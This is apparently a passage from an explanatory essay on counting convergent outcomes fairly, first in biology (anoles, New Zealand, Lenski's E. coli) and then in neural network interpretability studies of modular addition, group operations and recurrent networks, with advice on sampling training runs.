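|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk and ground | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grass and bush | Yes | Yes | No |
| Crown, giant species | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trunk and crown | Yes | No | Yes |
| Twig | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trunk | No | No | Yes |

"Yes" means that the result was statistically significant. Five of the six types pass on one measure, four on another and three on the third, and only the giant anoles of the treetops pass on all three. The other types may still be convergent, since a group can be too small for a test to detect it. But a researcher who tried all three measures and published only the most favourable result would exaggerate the case for convergence.

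The number of types was also uncertain in the mainland survey described earlier. Its criteria allowed 8, 18, 27 or 73 body types among the same species, and the share of types found on both islands and the mainland was 63% with 8 types and 38% with 73. On its main tree, *The existence and evolution of morphotypes in Anolis lizards* counts 74 shifts to a new type, and 60 of them (81%) were to a type that another lineage also reached. However, only 23 of the 37 types (62%) were reached by more than one lineage.

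Anoles therefore converged a lot and the skulls very little. Much of this difference probably comes from relatedness. Anoles are one group of similar lizards that have spread over the islands for tens of millions of years, while crocodylians and mammals have been separate for more than 300 million. The studies also used different measures. Mahler and colleagues tested whether anoles match more closely than chance would predict, while Melstrom and colleagues measured how much of the variation diet explains, which can be small even when matches are more common than chance would predict. The choice of animals may matter too. *The existence and evolution of morphotypes in Anolis lizards* raises the possibility that anoles evolve in an ordinary way but that biologists have studied them unusually well. Applying the same tests to lizard groups that nobody chose for their convergence would be the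 right check.

### New Zealand as a test of prediction

New Zealand can test the idea that the same environments produce the same animals. Someone who believes this should be able to predict what would evolve on large, isolated islands without ground-living mammals. Whether the prediction succeeds depends on how specific it is.

| Prediction | What happened in New Zealand |
|---|---|
| Other animals evolve mammal-like bodies | Mostly false, although one bat spends part of its time on the ground |
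| Some birds lose the ability to fly | True, and parrots and wrens did so separately |
| Large plant-eaters live on the ground | True, although they were moas, which are birds |

These predictions are easy to write with hindsight, so getting two out of three right means nothing. A fair test would begin with a rule for choosing islands, such as all those above a certain size that had no ground mammals for ten million years. Researchers would then write down predictions before examining the animals, and count failures as well as successes. New Zealand would count as one trial, however many strange species it has, because the absence of ground mammals affected all of them.

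The example is stronger against the claim that life on an Earth-like planet would look much like ours. Blount and colleagues also list carnivorous parrots, giant eagles, giant snails and shrubs that grow their leaves on the inside among New Zealand's oddities. New Zealand has the same physics as the rest of Earth, and its plants and animals share their ancestry with those elsewhere. If the absence of one group made this much difference, a planet where life began separately could differ far more. Defenders of convergence can reply that they expect the same kinds of traits, like flight or eyes, rather than the same fauna, but that is a weaker claim than the one New Zealand contradicts.

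### Twelve populations of bacteria

Lenski's *E. coli* experiment provides a complete list of trials that began in the same state, which none of these surveys can. By 2018, after more than 65,000 generations, only one of the twelve populations could feed on citrate. With so few populations, the true rate is uncertain even though every trial is counted. If each population is an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 38%.

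The researchers had frozen samples of every population every 500 generations, so they could test two plausible explanations for the trait's rarity. It might require one extremely rare mutation that could happen at any time, or it might require earlier mutations that made it possible. They revived bacteria from 16 points in the history of the successful population and replayed its evolution thousands of times. The trait evolved again only in populations started from generation 20,000 or later. Something had changed by then that made the trait more likely, so a single rate for *E. coli* would hide the difference between bacteria from before and after that point.

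Later work showed how the change might have happened. The ability was slightly beneficial in the original bacteria, but mutants that had it couldn't compete with others that were rapidly adapting to glucose, the main food. That adaptation then made the ability harmful. Further mutations, some apparently for feeding on a by-product of glucose, made it slightly beneficial again. By then, competition had eased enough for the mutants to survive and improve.

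Evolution in the same twelve populations looks much more repeatable in other respects. All of them became fitter, grew faster and evolved larger cells, while half evolved much higher mutation rates. Beneficial mutations often occurred in the same genes, but rarely at the same position in the DNA. In another experiment, researchers used a clone from each population at generation 2,000 to found three new populations, which they fed maltose instead of glucose. The 36 new populations began with very different fitness on maltose, but their fitness became similar within 1,000 generations. This is evidence that different histories can lead to equally good solvers, but not that the solvers had the same internal structure.

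The control has drawbacks. Anoles have been diversifying for tens of millions of years. If they had about one generation a year, the bacteria have been through less than 1% as many generations. A short experiment will miss innovations that need many preparatory steps, so rare outcomes look rarer than they would be over a longer history. The populations also began as identical copies in identical flasks, so they are probably more alike than separate lineages in nature. These errors act in opposite directions, but there's no reason to expect them to cancel.

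In the field experiments on evolution that Blount and colleagues describe, guppies evolved slower life histories where there were no predators, and lizards evolved shorter limbs where they had to use narrow perches. The responses were highly repeatable, and researchers knew how many populations they had started. But the populations often began with the same genetic variants, which makes similar responses more likely, and so far they have had few generations in which to evolve anything new.

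## Building a representative sample of trained networks

A researcher who studies neural networks can create her list of cases by choosing a set of training runs and carrying out all of them, whereas a biologist has to reconstruct hers from an evolutionary tree. Any rate the researcher calculates still applies only to runs like the ones she chose, so she should make the main choices before training anything.

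| Decision | Rule to set in advance | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Draw them at random from a defined family | Choosing tasks already known to have tidy solutions |
| Architecture, data and training settings | Write down the ranges and draw from them | Adjusting settings until a favourite structure appears |
| Seeds | Fix the number for each combination | Stopping when the results look right |
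| Performance | Set a required score on examples kept out of training | Redefining success after looking inside the networks |
| Mechanism | Include a category for "none of the known ones" | Forcing every network into a familiar type |
| Reporting | Publish a row for every run | Losing the failures and oddities |

The first rule is harder to follow than it looks because researchers tend to publish explanations of networks they managed to understand, so the tasks in well-known papers probably have unusually tidy solutions. To avoid this, she could draw from a family that mathematicians have already listed, such as small groups. A group is a set of operations, such as the 120 ways of reordering five cards, in which doing any two in a row is the same as doing a third, and each has an opposite that undoes it. There are 267 different groups of size 64 but only one of size 61, so an even draw from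 the whole list would contain a great many groups of size 64. She would do better to draw the sizes first and then one group of each size.

For each known mechanism, the fifth rule requires a test that some successful networks would fail. A network that fails every test stays in the count as unclassified. She can check the tests on networks whose weights she has written by hand to solve the task in an unusual way. If the tests assign these to a familiar type, they will also misclassify trained networks that solve it in unusual ways.

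### Networks that combine group elements

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained 56 small networks to combine two elements of a group, one for each combination of seven groups, four seeds and two architectures. The architectures were a plain network with one hidden layer and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers also trained the plain network with 50 seeds on the group of 120 reorderings of five objects.

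They proposed that the networks replace each element g with a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements, or ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation. The network then gives each possible answer c the score

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr(ρ(abc⁻¹)),

where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c, and tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest for the matrix that leaves everything unchanged, so the correct answer, c = ab, gets the highest score.

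Each group has several basic representations, and a network can use one or several of them. Chughtai and colleagues found that all their networks fitted the algorithm but that the choice of representations varied with the random seed. For permutations of five objects, most runs used two representations, some used more, and one six-dimensional representation never appeared in 50 runs. By the rule of three for samples with no exceptions, fewer than about 6% of such runs would use it. Chughtai and colleagues call the shared algorithm evidence for "weak universality" and the varying representations evidence against "strong universality".

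Matrices from the representations that the shared algorithm predicts accounted for at least 93% of the variation in the networks' input and output weights, and removing the predicted parts ruined performance. However, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Dashiell Stander and colleagues later trained networks on reorderings under identical conditions and concluded that they work differently, using cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. A network could contain the numbers that the first algorithm needs and still use them in another way, so measuring how well one algorithm fits is a poor way to count alternatives, even across many groups and seeds.

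### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to do it with 59 numbers instead of 12, and described two algorithms that begin by placing each number a on a circle at the angle θₐ = 2πka/59, where k is a whole number called the frequency.

The clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates, since cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead, which is

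cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2) × (cos((θₐ + θ_b)/2), sin((θₐ + θ_b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to identify the line. But when the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint falls near the centre, where the lines are hard to tell apart. A pizza network is therefore less confident about these pairs, while a clock network is equally confident about all pairs. Zhong and colleagues turned this difference into a measure from 0 to 1, on which their example pizza network scored 0.17 and their example clock network scored 0.85.

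Transformers use a mechanism called attention to decide how much weight to give each part of the input, and to multiply values. Zhong and colleagues varied its strength at random between zero, where every part gets the same fixed weight, and the normal level. Pizzas were more common at low strengths and clocks at high ones, and the switch happened at a higher strength in wider networks. They trained very wide networks with normal attention and found a pizza "after several tries". This is good evidence that such a network can be a pizza, but without the number of tries it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

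Zhong and colleagues kept only networks that got every held-out example right. Their main comparison of clocks and pizzas covered only those that had arranged the numbers in circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and 10%, 12% and 6% of those with two, three and four layers. In the rest, the numbers formed lines, looping curves or other patterns, and the detailed analysis of these was left for later. If half of the circular one-layer networks were clocks, the share of clocks among all one-layer networks could be anywhere from 17% to 83%, depending on how many of the others were clocks.

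Some of the networks that failed the circularity test may still be mostly circular. Zhong and colleagues scored the circularity of the four main directions in each network's arrangement of the numbers and required an average of 99.5%. A network with three perfect scores and one of 97% would average 99.25% and fail.

### Whether clocks and pizzas are the same

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two kinds of network use one algorithm. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined each group as a whole. In their model, a first-layer neuron receives the input

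cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the group's activity lies on a flat disc, which is what the pizza algorithm produces. If the shifts are unrelated, it lies on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The clock's circle cannot arise in the first layer in either case.

They downloaded one "clock" network and one "pizza" network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found the same disc in both. They then trained hundreds of networks and compared the positions at which neurons responded most strongly. The distance between the results for networks with fixed attention and those with normal attention was 0.03, compared with 0.29 between a plain network that added its two inputs and one that kept them separate.

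This is convincing evidence that clocks and pizzas are much more alike in the first layer than Zhong and colleagues thought, but weaker evidence that there is no difference worth counting. Zhong and colleagues had also measured whether a network's output responds in the same way to small changes in either input. On that measure, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a distance of 0.78 between the two kinds of attention, which they label "very strong". They argue that the measure doesn't always separate the two architectures, since networks with normal attention range widely between the extremes. Zhong and colleagues had suspected that hybrids existed. If the networks form a continuum, a count of clocks and pizzas depends on where researchers draw the line, and they should publish the distribution of scores instead.

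The analysis also assumes that neurons have the form above. McCracken and colleagues found that this form fitted well across many architectures, seeds and settings, but a method that starts from it can't easily detect a network that works differently. The networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside are the obvious place to look for one.

McCracken and colleagues make a broader claim, that all these networks follow an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem says, for example, that only one number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, and that number is 10. A network can similarly combine several frequencies, each of which narrows down the answer without settling it. If it picks its frequencies at random, the correct answer will beat every rival by more than a share δ of the top score, with probability at least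 ρ, when the number of frequencies m satisfies

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1],

where n is the number of numbers on the clock face. For n = 59, a margin of 10% and a probability of 90%, five frequencies are enough. For n = 5,900, nine are enough.

This helps to explain why networks trained from different seeds differ in their details. With 59 numbers there are 29 distinct frequencies and 118,755 ways to choose five of them, and at least nine in ten random choices will work. Two networks could therefore follow the same template without sharing any frequencies. A network could also solve the task without fitting the template, by adding in decimal digits and subtracting 59 from any total above 58.

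Not all researchers have adopted the unified view. For example, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) still describes the clock and the pizza as distinct solutions that different architectures reach, though only in its summary of earlier work.

### Recurrent networks across 96 designs

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) came closer to the procedure above in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They combined four types of recurrent network, two activation functions (which turn a unit's input into its output), three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of the 96 combinations with 30 seeds on each of three tasks, for a total of 2,880 networks per task. The tasks were to remember the latest value of each of three on/off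 signals, to produce a wave of a requested frequency, and to keep a running total of one noisy signal while ignoring another.

The first of two comparisons used SVCCA, the similarity score that Lan and colleagues used to compare features. The scores mostly grouped the networks by architecture. In one task, a trained network scored as more similar to some untrained networks than to another trained network with a different activation function. A high score could therefore reflect a shared design rather than a shared solution, so untrained networks are a useful baseline here too.

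The second comparison used fixed points, which are states that a network stays in while its input doesn't change. In the memory task, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three on/off values, and several unstable ones that steered it from one memory to another. The researchers drew each network's fixed points as a graph, with arrows for the possible moves between them, and the graphs were very similar across architectures.

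To compare the graphs, the researchers discarded networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number. These were less than 10% of the total, but that could still be more than 200 networks. A discarded network may store its memories in another way, or the search may have missed a fixed point. At least nine in ten networks had the same number of fixed points, which is strong evidence for a claim about most networks. The similarity of the remaining graphs is weaker evidence, because the researchers had already removed the networks most likely to differ.

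More recent studies find more variety. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether they had seen an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers replaced the activity of each set of units in a network with its activity on a different input, and checked how often the output changed to match that input. They defined circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set for which the output matched more than 90% of the time.

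| Circuit size | Networks |
|---|---|
| 2 units | 10 |
| 3 units | 19 |
| 4 units | 1 |

A cut-off can exaggerate differences in circuit size between networks. If the cut-off is 90%, and swapping two particular units works 91% of the time in one network and 89% in another, the first has a circuit of two units and the second needs at least three, although the networks may work in nearly the same way. *Same behavior, different mechanism* acknowledges this problem and reports that circuit size can change during training while accuracy stays the same.

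*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) trained networks to switch between rhythms that resemble brain waves. In every run, the units for the theta rhythm stayed largely separate from those for the other three rhythms, but the relations among those three varied. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026) used the same kinds of task as Maheswaranathan and colleagues and tested which internal connections could be removed without harming performance. The answer depended on the task and the individual network, but three seeds per task are too few to show how often each pattern occurs.

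Studies like these need a common way to measure variety. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) describes a 2025 framework from Huang and colleagues that compares separately trained networks by their weights, by how their activity changes over time, and by how much their errors differ on kinds of input absent from training. The first two can make networks look more different than they are. For example, swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the list of weights but not the mechanism. Errors on unfamiliar inputs don't have this problem, and they can distinguish networks that all score 100% on the original task.

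### How to spend 600 runs

Suppose a researcher can train 600 networks and plans to use 20 tasks, three architectures and ten seeds. If results from different seeds of the same task and architecture correlate at r = 0.8, the formula for related trials gives 600 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 73 independent runs. One seed per combination would give 60, so the other 540 runs add the equivalent of only 13. Using those runs to cover more tasks would help much more.

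| Tasks | Architectures | Seeds | Independent runs, if only seeds are related |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 10 | 73 |
| 40 | 3 | 5 | 143 |
| 100 | 3 | 2 | 333 |
| 200 | 3 | 1 | 600 |

If all the networks she sampled shared a structure, she could rule out exception rates above about 4% with the first design and above 0.5% with the last. These limits are too low if different architectures also tend to agree on a given task. With a correlation of 0.5 between architectures, the first design gives about as much information as 33 independent runs, and the last about as much as 300.

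New tasks also cost more than new seeds, because someone has to design each one and work out how to recognise its solutions. If setting up another combination of task and architecture costs as much as C runs, the best number of seeds for each is

√(C(1 − r)/r).

With r = 0.8, this gives one seed if C is 4 and five seeds if C is 100. With r = 0.2, it gives four seeds if C is 4 and 20 if C is 100.

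A researcher can estimate r, the correlation between same-task, same-architecture networks in whether they have a given structure, with a small pilot study that trains several seeds on each of a few varied tasks. If p is the share of all networks with the structure, and D is the share of same-task, same-architecture pairs in which only one network has it, then r = 1 − D / (2p(1 − p)). For example, if half of the networks have the structure and only one network has it in 10% of these pairs, r is 0.8.

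Whether extra seeds are useful depends on what the researcher is counting. In the study by Chughtai and colleagues, networks trained from different seeds all fitted the same algorithm but differed in their representations. Extra seeds would therefore add little to a study of the algorithm and a lot to a study of the representations. If the claim concerns one task, such as path integration, the researcher can't add tasks and should use the runs to vary the architecture, data and training settings.

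### Models too large to retrain

Small tasks make it practical to train many networks, but the results may not apply to large models. The question "What month is six months after August?" requires addition modulo 12. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers such questions with a general base-10 addition mechanism, which it also uses for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. A small network trained only on modular addition has no general adder to reuse, so even thousands of them would be a poor guide to this model. The large model does resemble the small networks in running several computations in parallel, each of which is ambiguous until the model combines them.

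Retraining takes a lot of computing even for small models. Zhong and colleagues used 226 days of GPU time, though they expect that repeating the work would take much less. Few groups could train a large language model even twice to compare the results, so researchers mostly study models that already exist. Many of those learned from overlapping text with similar methods. If the results from 30 such models had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, they would count as about three independent results. Several versions adapted from one original model would count for even less, because they started from the same weights.

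A researcher can get some evidence about larger models by training small models of increasing size on the same text. If the share of models with a given mechanism stays the same as size grows a hundredfold, it's more reasonable to expect that mechanism in larger models. She can also train some of the small models on different text to see how much of their agreement comes from shared data.

Unfamiliar mechanisms are also harder to find in larger models. *Same behavior, different mechanism* tested all 16,384 combinations of 14 attention heads in GPT-2 small and in each of five models that differed from one another only in random seed. Testing every combination of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would be impossible, so researchers must decide where to look, and they usually know best how to look for mechanisms that others have already described.

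Suppose half of all models use a familiar mechanism, which researchers recognise 90% of the time, and half use unfamiliar ones, which they work out 20% of the time. The familiar mechanism will then make up 82% of the explained models. If the researchers also report that they couldn't explain 45% of the models, readers can tell that the familiar mechanism's true share of all models lies between 45% and 90%.

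### What existing studies could still report

Several of these studies could become more useful without any new training.

| Study | What it could add |
|---|---|
| Chughtai and colleagues | How well a coset mechanism fits each of the networks |
| Zhong and colleagues | The number of runs behind each percentage, and results for the non-circular networks |
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues | The number of fixed points in each discarded network |
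| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | Whether they trained 703 networks in total, as the main text implies, or 703 of each architecture, as the appendix states |

In new studies, researchers should above all report how many runs they started, how many reached the performance bar, and how many they then left out and why. They should also break the results down by setting, repeat the classification with a stricter and a looser cut-off, and say how they chose any network they analyse in detail.

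Researchers who want others to be able to examine a particular network should publish its trained weights, because the seed may not be enough to reproduce it. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studied networks of about 12,000 weights that memorise their training examples and only later, quite suddenly, start to get new ones right. Changing the hardware, or just the order in which the computer added up numbers, made some failed seeds succeed and some successful seeds fail, but the overall success rate did not detectably change. A success rate can therefore be reproducible even when the individual runs are not.
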